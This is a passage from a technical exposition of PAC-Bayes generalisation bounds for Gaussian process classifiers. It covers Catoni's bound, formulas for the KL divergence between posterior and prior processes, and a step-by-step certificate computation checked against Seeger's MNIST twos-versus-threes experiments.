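| Its 2025 refinement | (√(r + B(1 − r)/2) + √(B(1 − r)/2))² | 6.18% | 41.25% |

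No closed formula is always the tightest. At an empirical risk of 1%, the new refinement of Tolstikhin and Seldin's formula comes closest to the numerical inverse, but at 30% the old square-root form does. García-Pérez and colleagues find that the tightest formula is always one of these two or their own refinement of Pinsker's inequality. There is little reason to use any of the three for a certificate, since the numerical inverse always gives a bound at least as low and takes almost no time to compute.

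### Catoni's form

Olivier Catoni's monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* contains a bound that is not a looser version of the kl theorem and can be lower. For any β > 0 fixed before seeing the sample, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−β R_S(Q) − (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − e^(−β)).

The term ln(2√n) has gone. To see why, replace the binary kl in the proof with

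C_β(q, p) = −ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−β))) − βq.

For a binomial count k, the average of e^(−βk) is exactly (1 − p(1 − e^(−β)))ⁿ. The average of exp(n C_β(k/n, p)) is therefore exactly 1, whereas the corresponding sum in the kl version can be as large as 2√n. The rest of the proof is the same, and because ln 1 = 0, this average adds no term to the bound.

The drawback is having to choose β in advance. For the clinic, the best value is about 1.55, which gives a bound of 4.54%. Any β between about 1.2 and 2 gives a lower bound than the 4.66% from the kl theorem. A poor choice can give a much higher one, such as 6.9% at β = 5 or 22.8% at β = 0.1.

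The best β depends on the empirical risk and the KL divergence, which nobody knows before training. Trying many values and reporting the lowest bound would invalidate the guarantee, because the bound for each β can fail on different samples. Alquier describes the standard remedy, which is to fix a finite list of values in advance and divide δ among them. With ten values, this adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the budget. If one of the ten is close to 1.55, the clinic's bound is 4.60%, still slightly below the kl theorem's.

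### The limit of this proof technique

Both theorems come from the same argument with a different function measuring the discrepancy between the two risks. Foong and colleagues asked how low a bound this argument could give with any convex function Δ(q, p) in that role. The general theorem, due to Germain and others, is

Δ(R_S(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q||P) + ln(I/δ)] / n,

where I is the largest average of exp(n Δ(k/n, p)) over binomial counts k, for any p. Choosing the binary kl makes I at most 2√n, and choosing Catoni's function makes it 1.

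A function that rises more steeply than the kl might seem to give a lower bound. However, Foong and colleagues prove that every convex Δ satisfies

Δ(q, p) ≤ kl(q||p) + (ln I)/n.

A larger I cancels or outweighs any gain from replacing the kl with another Δ. No Δ can therefore give a smaller upper bound on the risk than the kl theorem would give with I = 1, that is, without the ln(2√n) term. Catoni's bound attains this value if β happens to be optimal for the given sample and posterior.

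In practice Δ has to be fixed before the sample is drawn, so what matters is the bound's average over samples. This average also cannot be below the average of the kl expression without ln(2√n). Foong and colleagues leave open whether some Δ always attains this limit, and whether the expression is itself a valid bound, a question Langford posed in 2002.

For the clinic, the limit is 4.54%, so a better Δ could improve on the kl theorem by at most 0.12 percentage points. The difference is larger for small samples. With 30 examples, an empirical risk of 2%, a KL divergence of 1 nat and δ = 0.1, the kl theorem gives a bound of 23.2% and the limit is 16.1%.

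Other ways to get a tighter bound have to change a different part of the argument. Maurer identifies Markov's inequality as the loosest step. He also shows that the average discrepancy for a single function is at least √n, so a sharper calculation of that average cannot remove the logarithm of n. Some theorems do remove it, but they multiply the KL divergence by a constant greater than 1. For the clinic, a constant of 1.1 would add 10 nats and save 4.95.

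*Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* replaces the KL divergence with a different measure of the distance between posterior and prior, so the limit that Foong and colleagues proved does not apply to it.

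## The KL divergence between posterior and prior process

The KL divergence accounts for 100 of the 110 nats in the clinic's budget, so it largely determines the certificate. KL(Q||P) is the average, over functions drawn from Q, of the log of the ratio of Q's density to P's. This definition is easy to apply to distributions over lists of n numbers, but harder to apply to a GP, because each function drawn from it has infinitely many values. The theorem requires the divergence between distributions over whole functions, because a function's true error depends on its value at every possible input.

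Matthews, Hensman and colleagues (2015) explain in *On Sparse Variational Methods and the Kullback-Leibler Divergence between Stochastic Processes* that ordinary densities don't exist for whole functions. A density is a probability per unit of volume, and in infinitely many dimensions the only measure of volume that is unchanged by shifts and finite on small regions is zero everywhere. The KL divergence needs only the density of Q relative to P, which can still exist.

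### Why only the training inputs count

Write f_* for the function's values at any finite list of new inputs. The prior and the posterior factorise as

P(f_S, f_*) = P(f_S) × P(f_* | f_S)

Q(f_S, f_*) = Q(f_S) × P(f_* | f_S).

The second factor is the same in both lines because training changes only the distribution of the function values at the training inputs. Exact Bayesian inference also leaves this factor unchanged, because the labels depend on the function only through f_S and so give no further information about the function elsewhere once f_S is known. Reeb and colleagues point out that in GP regression this conditional distribution depends on neither the labels nor the noise level, although the full posterior depends on both.

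When we divide Q by P, the common factor cancels and leaves Q(f_S)/P(f_S). The divergence on the training inputs and any new inputs together is therefore KL(Q(f_S)||P(f_S)).

*Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) proves that the KL divergence between two processes is the supremum, or least upper bound, of the KL divergences between their distributions at finite sets of inputs. Adding inputs to a set never lowers its divergence, and every set that contains the training inputs has the same divergence, so the supremum is KL(Q(f_S)||P(f_S)), a divergence between two n-dimensional Gaussians. Seeger reached the same result by reweighting the prior process by Q(f_S)/P(f_S) and checking that this gives the posterior process.

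Suppose there is one training input, where the prior variance is 1 and the posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.5. The divergence there is 0.60 nats. At a new input one length scale away, the posterior has mean 0.61 and variance 0.82, and the divergence at that input alone is 0.19 nats. The divergence over both inputs together is still 0.60 nats, and it would stay the same with a million new inputs.

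### Seeger's formula

On the training inputs, the prior is N(0, K_S) and the posterior is N(K_S α, Σ). Write m for the posterior mean K_S α, |·| for a determinant and tr for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The logarithm of the density ratio at f_S is

½ ln(|K_S|/|Σ|) − ½ (f_S − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f_S − m) + ½ f_Sᵀ K_S⁻¹ f_S.

Now we average over f_S drawn from Q. The middle quadratic form averages to n, and the last one to tr(K_S⁻¹Σ) + mᵀK_S⁻¹m. Since m = K_S α, the final term equals αᵀK_S α, and the result is

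KL(Q||P) = ½ ln(|K_S|/|Σ|) + ½ tr(K_S⁻¹Σ) + ½ αᵀK_S α − n/2.

With one training input, prior variance 1, posterior mean μ and posterior variance v, the KL divergence reduces to ½(v − 1 − ln v + μ²). For μ = 1 and v = 0.5, the logarithm contributes 0.35 nats, the trace and the −n/2 together contribute −0.25, and the mean contributes 0.50. The table lists the KL divergence for several posteriors alongside the Gibbs error each achieves on the training example, whose label is +1.

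| Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Gibbs error | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 15.9% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.9% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.01 | almost 0% | 2.31 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.001% | 4.60 |

Reducing the variance can lower the Gibbs error with only a small increase in the KL divergence. With the mean at 1, halving the variance adds 0.10 nats to the KL divergence and halves the error to 7.9%. Reaching the same error by moving the mean alone would require a mean of 1.41 and raise the KL divergence to 1 nat.

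Seeger's thesis applies the formula to minimum relative entropy discrimination, a probabilistic version of the support vector machine that changes only the mean of the prior process. The KL divergence then reduces to ½ αᵀK_S α. But the variance keeps its prior value even next to the training data, so the Gibbs classifier is likely to do much worse than the Bayes classifier near the boundary between the classes.

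### Two correlated training inputs

Now consider the case with a second training input. The posterior covariance matrix is half the prior one, so the variance is again 0.5 at each input, and the posterior mean is 1 or −1 according to the label. The Gibbs error is then 7.9% on each example. Halving the covariance adds 0.19 nats to the KL divergence for any correlation ρ between the inputs. Moving the mean adds 1/(1 + ρ) nats if the labels agree and 1/(1 − ρ) if they differ. The totals for the RBF kernel are as follows.

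| Distance between the inputs | Correlation ρ | KL, same label | KL, opposite labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 2 length scales | 0.14 | 1.07 | 1.35 |
| 1 length scale | 0.61 | 0.82 | 2.73 |
| ½ length scale | 0.88 | 0.72 | 8.70 |

Two examples that are far apart add twice as much to the KL divergence as one. If they are close together and have the same label, the second adds very little, since similar values at the two points were already likely under the prior. Close examples with opposite labels add a lot because the function has to change sign over a distance at which it is likely to be nearly constant under the prior.

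### The Laplace form

The Laplace approximation gives Σ a special structure that makes the formula simpler and numerically safer. Let f̂ = K_S α̂ be the peak of the exact posterior, and let W be the diagonal matrix with entries

wᵢ = s(f̂ᵢ) × s(−f̂ᵢ),

where s is the logistic function. Each wᵢ measures how sharply the log-likelihood of label i curves at the peak, and none exceeds ¼. The posterior covariance is Σ = (K_S⁻¹ + W)⁻¹. Define

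A = I + W^½ K_S W^½,

where I is the n-by-n identity matrix. Then |K_S|/|Σ| = |A| and tr(K_S⁻¹Σ) = tr A⁻¹, so

KL(Q||P) = ½ ln|A| + ½ tr A⁻¹ + ½ α̂ᵀK_S α̂ − n/2.

The weights in the posterior mean are α̂ᵢ = tᵢ s(−tᵢ f̂ᵢ). To evaluate the formula, Seeger computes the Cholesky decomposition A = LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular, which takes on the order of n³ operations. The log-determinant of A is then twice the sum of the logarithms of L's diagonal entries. He advises against computing matrix inverses directly, which is less stable.

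With C = 1, the earlier Laplace posterior for a single example (mean 0.40, variance 0.81) has a KL divergence of only 0.09 nats from the prior and a Gibbs error of 33% on that example.

The method also keeps the posterior close to the prior when there are two examples. If they are one length scale apart and have the same label, the posterior means are both 0.58, the KL divergence is 0.23 nats and the Gibbs error is 25%. If they have opposite labels, the means are only 0.18 and −0.18. The KL divergence falls to 0.11 nats, but the Gibbs error rises to 42%. So labels that contradict the kernel's assumptions can increase the empirical Gibbs risk rather than the KL divergence.

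Seeger traces this trade-off to individual examples. Call tᵢ f̂ᵢ the margin of example i, which is positive when the fitted function has the correct sign. The mean term is then a sum over examples,

½ α̂ᵀK_S α̂ = ½ Σᵢ g(tᵢ f̂ᵢ), with g(u) = u s(−u).

The function g peaks at a margin of about 1.28, so no example adds more than 0.14 nats to this term. An example with a margin of 5 adds 0.02. A misclassified example contributes a negative amount, such as −0.37 nats at a margin of −1, although the sum can't be negative. When the method leaves a difficult example misclassified, the training error is higher but the function is simpler.

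### The sparse form

Sparse methods reduce the cost of the calculation as well as the cost of training. In the method that Seeger uses, the posterior covariance again has the form (K_S⁻¹ + D)⁻¹ with D diagonal, but D has non-zero entries only for an active set of k training examples. Let K_I be the kernel matrix of the active inputs, D_I the corresponding k-by-k block of D, and β the k weights in the posterior mean. With B = I + D_I^½ K_I D_I^½, where I is now the k-by-k identity matrix, the divergence is

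KL(Q||P) = ½ ln|B| + ½ tr B⁻¹ + ½ βᵀK_I β − k/2.

This is exact for the sparse posterior because n − k of the eigenvalues of its full n-by-n matrix A equal 1, and an eigenvalue of 1 adds nothing to the divergence.

Factorising B takes on the order of k³ operations. The empirical Gibbs risk takes longer, because computing the variance at each of the n examples still takes on the order of k² operations. The whole bound therefore takes on the order of nk² operations. For n = 5,000 and k = 500, it needs 2.5 million kernel values instead of 25 million.

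Matthews and colleagues extend the result from training inputs to inducing points, which can lie anywhere in the input space. If Q changes the distribution of the function only through its values f_Z at a set of inputs Z, the same cancellation gives KL(Q||P) = KL(Q(f_Z)||P(f_Z)). Software for variational sparse GPs already computes this KL term, which is part of the training objective. Reeb and colleagues note that a developer can choose the inducing points after seeing the data without adding a penalty to the bound, because the points belong to Q and not to P.

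With inducing points, however, computing the divergence at the training inputs is a mistake. If the changed input in the earlier example is an inducing point and the only training input lies one length scale away, the divergence at the training input is 0.19 nats. The theorem requires the divergence between the full processes, which is 0.60 nats.

### Uncertainty removed and the size of the mean

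The log-determinant has an interpretation in information theory, which Flynn (2025) sets out for regression in *Relative Information Gain and Gaussian Process Regression*. If we measure a GP's values at n inputs with Gaussian noise of variance 1/η, the measurements provide

½ ln|ηK_S + I|

nats of information about the function. This is called the information gain. In the Laplace formula, wᵢ takes the place of η, so ½ ln|A| is the information gain from n measurements with noise variances 1/wᵢ. As wᵢ is at most ¼, each label counts as a measurement with a noise variance of at least 4.

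Together, the terms ½ tr A⁻¹ and −n/2 subtract half the effective dimension from the information gain. The effective dimension is the sum of 1 − 1/aⱼ over the eigenvalues aⱼ of A, and is roughly how many independent features of the function the data determine. It is at most twice the information gain, so the difference is never negative.

Information accumulates slowly when examples resemble one another. With C = 1 and a noise variance of 4, the first measurement at an input provides 0.11 nats, while a thousand measurements there provide only 2.76 nats in total. The KL divergence per example can therefore fall as the sample grows, which tightens the bound.

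Flynn finds that the information gain can grow faster than the effective dimension by a factor of ln n. When it does, standard PAC-Bayes bounds for regression shrink more slowly with n than the best possible rate. To fix this, Flynn compares Q not with the prior but with a second posterior that gives the data less weight.

The remaining term, ½ αᵀK_S α, is half the squared kernel (RKHS) norm of the posterior mean function. This norm is large for functions that the prior makes improbable, either because their values are large compared with √C or because they vary quickly compared with the length scale. Fitting opposite labels at nearby inputs requires the mean function to vary quickly, which makes the term large.

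The two parts can change in opposite directions. With C = 100 instead of 1, a posterior with mean 1 and variance 0.5 at a single input has a mean term of 0.005 nats. But the reduction in variance from prior to posterior is now much larger and contributes more to the divergence, so the total rises from 0.60 to 2.16 nats.

A small KL divergence indicates that training moved the distribution little, but it is not evidence that the prior was true. If training leaves the distribution unchanged, the divergence is zero, yet a Gibbs classifier that draws from a zero-mean prior is wrong half the time. The earlier classifier that outputs +1 in both regions has a KL divergence of just 4.1 nats for 1,000 examples, and only its 10% training error reveals that its kernel is unsuitable.

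### When the divergence is infinite

The KL divergence is infinite whenever Q gives positive probability to a set of functions that has probability zero under P, and the bound on the error rate is then 100%. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) warns that this happens easily with distributions over functions, even when P and Q each look harmless.

A GP prior gives probability zero to any single function, so a deterministic posterior, concentrated on one function such as the posterior mean, has infinite divergence from the prior. Even reducing the variance to 1% of its prior value in all 5,000 directions, with the mean unchanged, would give a divergence of about 9,000 nats. With 5,000 examples, the bound on the error rate would then be at least 83%, however few training errors there were. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the Bayes classifier when it is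 treated as a posterior with no variance.

The KL divergence between posterior and prior process can be infinite when a sparse method is degenerate. Reeb and colleagues give the example of a sparse GP that fixes the function's values at the inducing points instead of giving them a distribution. Another degenerate method writes the function as a weighted sum of k fixed functions with random weights. Its draws all lie in a k-dimensional space, which has probability zero under a GP prior with the RBF kernel. Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, prove that the divergence is infinite in both directions for a wide class of models with finitely many parameters, including common Bayesian neural networks. They stress that such a model may still approximate the GP well. Seeger's sparse method avoids the infinite divergence because it retains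 the prior's variation at inputs other than the active points.

A developer who uses a weighted sum of k functions can put the prior on the weights instead. The KL divergence between the posterior and prior over the weights is then finite in the usual Gaussian case, and Burt and colleagues show that it is at least as large as the divergence between the corresponding distributions over functions. The PAC-Bayes theorem also requires the k functions to be fixed independently of the training sample.

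Suppose Q is a zero-mean GP whose kernel is c times the prior's. At any N inputs with an invertible kernel matrix, the divergence is (N/2)(c − 1 − ln c). With c = 1.01, this is only 25 nats for a million inputs, but it grows without limit as we add more, so a 1% change in the variance everywhere makes the divergence infinite. An ordinary posterior's covariance function also differs from its prior's, but only in n directions.

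Not every change of kernel has this effect, but the formulas above assume that P and Q share the same kernel parameters, so they no longer apply if a developer retunes the kernel during training and keeps the old prior.

Other researchers have dealt with infinite KL divergences by using a different divergence. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* uses the Wasserstein distance, and *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) modifies the KL divergence so that it stays finite. Both are designed for training, and neither can simply replace KL(Q||P) in the PAC-Bayes theorem, because the theorem's change-of-measure step is specific to the KL divergence.

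Evaluating the KL divergence at a random selection of inputs is no substitute for the divergence between the full processes, because Burt and colleagues point out that it can give a finite number when the true divergence is infinite. Even when the true divergence is finite, this approach generally underestimates it. The approximate methods that Burt and colleagues tested also overfitted to some extent.

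### Conditioning the prior on the training labels

The posterior doesn't have to be Gaussian. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (Bernstein, 2023) analyses a simpler construction, in which functions are drawn from the prior until one labels every training example correctly. The distribution of that function, Q, is the prior conditioned on fitting all the labels. McAllester's early PAC-Bayes theorems covered posteriors of this kind.

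Let P_Y be the prior probability that a random function fits every label. Conditioning removes the functions that fail and multiplies the probability of the rest by 1/P_Y. The density ratio is therefore 1/P_Y for every function that Q can produce, and

KL(Q||P) = ln(1/P_Y) = −ln P_Y.

The empirical Gibbs risk is zero, so the bound on the Gibbs risk becomes

R(Q) ≤ 1 − exp(−[ln(1/P_Y) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n).

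For 5,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a prior that fits all the labels with a probability P_Y of only 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ has a KL divergence of 100 nats and gives an error bound of 2.2%. If the length scale is so short that the function's values are independent, P_Y is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁵. The KL divergence is then 3,466 nats and the bound is 50.1%, slightly worse than guessing. Such a prior would fit any other labels with the same probability, so fitting the training labels perfectly is not evidence that the classifier will generalise.

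The conditioned prior has the smallest KL divergence from the prior of any posterior with zero training error. For any such posterior Q′, the divergence from the prior is ln(1/P_Y) plus the divergence of Q′ from the conditioned prior, and the second term can't be negative.

If we assume that there is no label noise, P_Y is also the marginal likelihood. With logistic noise the link is looser. Write L for the marginal likelihood and P(S | f) for the probability of the training labels given f. Rearranging an identity from Matthews and colleagues gives, for any posterior Q,

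KL(Q||P) = −ln L + E_Q[ln P(S | f)] + KL(Q||exact posterior).

For the exact Bayesian posterior, the last term is zero. The middle term can't be positive, so the KL divergence is at most −ln L. A prior that gives the observed labels a high probability therefore guarantees a small complexity term for exact inference. A crude approximation to the posterior can make the last term large enough to remove this advantage.

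The obstacle to using the conditioned prior is computing P_Y, which is an n-dimensional integral. Simple sampling is hopeless when the probability is near 10⁻⁴⁴. Bernstein therefore introduces a second posterior, which draws the training values independently from a Gaussian with variance |K_S|^(1/n) and keeps only those with the correct signs. Writing t for the vector of labels, its KL divergence has a closed form,

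n(ln 2 − ½) + |K_S|^(1/n) × [(½ − 1/π) tr K_S⁻¹ + (1/π) tᵀK_S⁻¹t],

which is also an upper limit on ln(1/P_Y).

With a single training example, the closed form and the exact value are both ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For two examples with the same label, one length scale apart, the closed form gives 1.16 nats and the exact value is 1.04. The closed form is much less accurate when inputs nearly coincide, because the second posterior ignores their correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, it gives 3.01 nats, while the exact value is 0.74.

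Conditioning on every label is also a poor choice when some labels are wrong. For two examples with opposite labels and a correlation of 0.99, it gives a KL divergence of 3.79 nats, whereas the Laplace approximation would assign the two classes nearly equal probability at each example.

### The latent function and its sign

Reeb and colleagues remark that the true KL term for GP classification "has so far been merely upper bounded by its regression proxy". This is consistent with Seeger's formula, which is exact for distributions over latent functions, because the remark concerns distributions over the classifiers those functions define. Many latent functions agree in sign at every input and so produce the same labels.

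Classification errors depend only on the signs of the latent function, so we could apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to distributions over sign patterns instead of latent functions. Taking signs can't increase the KL divergence, because by the data processing inequality, which Burt and colleagues use in their proofs, transforming two random quantities in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart. A certificate based on the latent functions is valid, but it may be larger than necessary.

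If the input space contained only one point, a posterior with mean 1 and variance 0.5 would have a latent divergence of 0.60 nats from a standard normal prior. The latent value is positive with probability 92% under the posterior and 50% under the prior, so the divergence between the two distributions over its sign is only 0.42 nats. With an RBF kernel, multiplying every function in the prior by 10 makes the latent divergence infinite, but the divergence between the sign patterns is zero because no label changes.

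The conditioned prior has no gap because its density ratio depends only on the signs at the training inputs. For a Gaussian posterior, computing the exact divergence would require the joint probabilities of the signs at all inputs, which have no general closed form. Reeb and colleagues suggest looking for better bounds on this divergence.

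## Computing a certificate, with Seeger's digit experiments

Every term in the bound now has a formula, so a short computation after training produces a certificate. Reeb and colleagues observe that most earlier work used PAC-Bayes bounds to evaluate a finished classifier rather than to train one.

### The procedure

Once the developer has fixed δ and the kernel and trained the classifier on S, everything else is arithmetic. For the Laplace approximation, with W again the diagonal matrix of the weights wᵢ, the procedure is:

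```
given: kernel K and δ, fixed beforehand; n inputs x with labels t

1. K_S  = kernel matrix of the n inputs
2. α, W = Laplace fit to the labels (Newton's method)
3. L    = Cholesky factor of I + W^½ K_S W^½
4. for each example i:
       k  = column i of K_S
       μ  = k·α
       r  = solution of L r = W^½ k
       σ² = K(xᵢ, xᵢ) − r·r
       eᵢ = Φ(−tᵢ μ / σ)
   R_S = average of e₁, …, eₙ
5. KL   = sum of ln Lᵢᵢ + ½ (sum of squared entries of L⁻¹)
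          + ½ α·(K_S α) − n/2
6. B    = (KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / n
7. low = R_S, high = 1
   repeat 30 times:
       p = (low + high)/2
       if kl(R_S || p) > B: high = p, otherwise: low = p
8. report high, together with δ, n, the kernel, R_S and KL
```

Step 5 is the Laplace form of the KL divergence rewritten in terms of L. Step 7 is a bisection, which works because kl(R_S||p) increases as p moves up from R_S, so each comparison determines which half of the interval contains the answer. Thirty halvings shrink the interval to less than a billionth, and reporting its upper end means the remaining error can only loosen the bound.

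Stopping Newton's method before it reaches the peak doesn't invalidate the bound, as long as steps 4 and 5 use the same α and W. A numerical error in step 4 or 5 is more serious, because it can make the reported figure too low and no later step would correct it.

*Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same bound and the same numerical inversion for neural networks. Φ gives R_S(Q) directly for a GP classifier, but for a neural network R_S(Q) usually has no closed formula, so the developer has to estimate it from random draws of the weights and set aside part of δ for the estimation error.

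### Cost and numerical stability

The table gives the order of the number of operations in each step for the Laplace approximation and for Seeger's sparse method with k active examples.

| Step | Laplace | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel values | n² | nk |
| Fitting the posterior mean | n² on average | nk² |
| Cholesky factor | n³ | k³ |
| Empirical Gibbs risk | n³ | nk² |
| KL divergence | n³ | k³ |
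| Budget and bisection | Negligible | Negligible |

Computing the certificate can take longer than training the classifier. Seeger finds the Laplace mean with an iterative solver that never factorises a matrix, but the bound needs a variance at each of the n training inputs, and each variance takes on the order of n² operations. Memory also limits the Laplace version, which must store the full kernel matrix. Seeger's runs needed about 250 megabytes for 5,000 examples and 690 megabytes for 9,000.

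Using the Cholesky factor improves numerical stability as well as speed. The general formulas contain K_S⁻¹, and K_S is nearly singular whenever two training inputs almost coincide, as two scans of similar digits may. Rounding errors in the inverse can then be very large. The matrix A = I + W^½ K_S W^½ avoids this problem because its eigenvalues are all at least 1 and, since no weight exceeds ¼, at most 1 + λ/4, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of K_S. For the RBF kernel, λ cannot exceed nC. With n = 5,000 and C = 5, the eigenvalues of A therefore lie between 1 and 6,251, a range that double-precision arithmetic handles easily.

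Similarly, the triangular solve in step 4 gives the reduction in variance as a sum of squares, r·r, without forming the matrix M from the general formula.

### Twos against threes

In 2002 Seeger tested the procedure on the twos and threes from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. He had a pool of 12,089 training digits and a further 1,000 for testing. He repeated every experiment ten times.

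In each repetition, Seeger drew three separate sets from the pool and used the first two to choose the kernel parameters. For each candidate pair of parameters, he trained a classifier on one set, of 500 or 1,000 digits, and measured its Gibbs error on the other, of 1,000. He then used the pair that gave the lowest error to train a classifier on the third set, the sample S, and computed the bound from S with δ = 0.01. Because he chose the kernel using other digits, the prior was independent of S, as the theorem requires.

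For the sparse method, Seeger fixed k at a tenth of n. The algorithm picks its first three active examples at random and each later one by a score that favours the most informative example remaining. Like inducing points, the active set is part of Q, so using the labels in S to choose it adds no penalty to the bound, and trying several values of k would not add one either.

The technical report and Seeger's thesis give the same averages over the ten repetitions:

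| Method | n | Training risk | Test risk | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 500 | 3.60% | 4.69% | 18.2% |
| Laplace | 1,000 | 2.73% | 3.60% | 13.1% |
| Laplace | 2,000 | 2.43% | 2.80% | 10.9% |
| Laplace | 5,000 | 1.87% | 1.95% | 7.6% |
| Laplace | 9,000 | 1.78% | 1.72% | 7.1% |
| Sparse | 5,000 | 1.54% | 2.07% | 6.7% |
| Sparse | 9,000 | 1.01% | 1.16% | 5.0% |

Both risks are Gibbs risks. At n = 9,000, the Laplace classifier did slightly better on the test set than on its training data, which is unsurprising with only 1,000 test digits.

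In *PAC-Bayesian Generalisation Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, the journal version of the report, Seeger (2002) says that such bounds "can be very tight for moderate training sample sizes". This was fair by the standards of the time, when many bounds for kernel classifiers were above 100% at these sample sizes. But the bound is still three to four times the test risk. More data lowered both but hardly changed the ratio, which for Laplace was 3.9 at n = 500 and 4.1 at n = 9,000.

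The sparse method gave a better bound and was much faster. At n = 5,000, its ten repetitions took about 16 minutes in total on a workstation of the day, compared with nearly 13 hours for Laplace. Seeger warns against reading too much into the accuracy comparison, because the sparse method builds its Gaussian differently, by matching means and variances one example at a time.

At n = 5,000 the thesis gives the Laplace bound as 7.6% plus or minus 0.2 percentage points, a 95% interval for the mean over repetitions. The earlier report gives much narrower intervals around the same means. Even the thesis's intervals probably understate the variation, because the ten samples came from one pool of 12,089 digits, and two samples of 9,000 from that pool have about 6,700 digits in common.

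This interval describes how much the certificate varies from run to run. García-Pérez and colleagues report similar intervals for neural networks trained from ten random seeds, and point out that such intervals have nothing to do with the confidence in the bound itself. The value δ = 0.01 limits the chance that any one certificate is false, so the ten certificates behind a row of the table are all true with probability at least 90%.

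### One row by hand

Seeger doesn't list the KL divergences, but we can recover them approximately by running the last steps of the procedure backwards. For Laplace at n = 5,000, the training risk is 0.0187 and the bound is 0.076. The binary kl between them is

0.0187 ln(0.0187/0.076) + 0.9813 ln(0.9813/0.924) = −0.0262 + 0.0590 = 0.0328.

The budget is 0.0328 nats per example, or 164 nats for all 5,000 examples. Seeger used the older confidence term ln((n + 1)/δ), which is ln(500,100), or 13.1 nats. The remaining 151 nats are the KL divergence.

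Bisection narrows the range quickly. The first interval runs from 1.87% to 100%, and its midpoint, 50.9%, has a kl of 0.618, far above the allowed value. The next three midpoints, 26.4%, 14.1% and 8.0%, are also too high. The fifth, 4.9%, has a kl of only 0.013 and is too low. After five steps, the bound therefore lies between 4.9% and 8.0%, and further halvings give 7.6%. Using Maurer's confidence term instead of Seeger's would give 7.5%.

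If the KL divergence had been zero, the same training risk would have given a bound of 3.0%. Most of the gap between 1.9% and 7.6% therefore comes from how far training moved the classifier from its prior, and little comes from the choice of δ.

The same calculation for the other rows gives these values:

| Method | n | KL in nats | KL/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 500 | 39 | 0.078 |
| Laplace | 1,000 | 55 | 0.055 |
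| Laplace | 2,000 | 92 | 0.046 |
| Laplace | 5,000 | 151 | 0.030 |
| Laplace | 9,000 | 254 | 0.028 |
| Sparse | 5,000 | 139 | 0.028 |
| Sparse | 9,000 | 209 | 0.023 |

These values are calculated from averaged and rounded figures, not measured by Seeger, so the last digit is uncertain, but the pattern is clear. As n grows 18-fold, the Laplace KL divergence grows only about 6.5-fold. The divergence per example therefore falls by almost two thirds, as we would expect when later digit images resemble earlier ones.

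Part of the fall may come from the kernel, because Seeger chose it separately in each repetition. At n = 500 the most common choice was C = 50 with a length scale of 11.3, and at n = 5,000 it was C = 5 with length scales of 2.5 to 2.9. The rows therefore compare whole procedures, including the choice of kernel, and don't isolate the effect of n for a fixed prior.

### Other bounds on the same digits

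Seeger computed a different bound for the same sparse GP method to judge whether 6.7% is a good result. This bound applies to compression schemes, which are learning algorithms whose output can be reproduced by training on a small subset of the sample. The sparse method is a compression scheme because its active set is enough to rebuild the classifier.

The idea behind a compression bound is that the n − k examples outside the subset work almost like a test set. If someone had fixed the subset in advance, a classifier with true error p would make no mistakes on the others with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The algorithm chooses the subset after seeing the data, however, so the bound has to allow for every subset that it might have chosen. In the simplest version, with no errors outside the subset, this gives

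error ≤ 1 − exp(−[ln C(n, k) + ln(1/δ)]/(n − k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of size k. For n = 5,000 and k = 500, ln C(n, k) is about 1,621 nats and the bound is 30.3%. Seeger's refined version gave 30.5%, also with no errors outside the active set.

The 1,621 nats play the same role as the KL divergence, which was about 139 nats for the same method in the earlier experiment. The compression bound has the same penalty for every subset, while the PAC-Bayes bound has a small penalty if the prior made the posterior likely.

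Seeger also applied the compression bound to the support vector machine (SVM), a kernel classifier without a probabilistic model. An SVM depends only on its support vectors, the training examples near the boundary between the classes or on the wrong side of it. At n = 5,000, the SVM had about 371 support vectors.

| Bound | Classifier | n = 5,000: bound | n = 5,000: test error | n = 9,000: bound | n = 9,000: test error |
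|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes | Sparse GP, Gibbs | 6.7% | 2.07% | 5.0% | 1.16% |
| Compression | Sparse GP, Bayes | 30.5% | 0.58% | 30.4% | 0.30% |
| Compression | SVM | 25.1% | 0.48% | 21.3% | 0.36% |

The sparse GP's compression bound barely changes between the two sample sizes because k remains a tenth of n. The SVM's bound falls because the share of support vectors drops from 7.4% to 5.9%.

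This comparison is not quite like for like, because the compression bounds apply to deterministic classifiers and the PAC-Bayes bound applies to the Gibbs classifier. The deterministic classifiers made fewer errors here, so the method with the best guarantee had the worst test error, which Seeger calls an unresolved dilemma. Even when doubled to cover the Bayes classifier, the PAC-Bayes bound is 13.4%, less than half of 30.5%.

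Seeger found no SVM-specific bound that beat the plain compression bound on this task. Many SVM bounds depend on the margin, roughly the distance between the boundary and the nearest training examples. One well-known margin bound drops below 100% only when n exceeds 34,816. Another, by Ralf Herbrich and Thore Graepel, needs a normalised margin above 0.91. The SVMs that Seeger trained on 5,000 digits had a margin of 0.024, which gave an upper bound of 1,628% on the error rate.

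He argues that these bounds use too little of what the algorithm learned. A compression bound gives the same number to any two algorithms that reach the same k with the same errors, and the minimum margin depends on a few extreme examples. The KL divergence compares the whole posterior with the prior, so prior knowledge about the task can reduce it.

### Why Seeger would not choose a kernel with the bound

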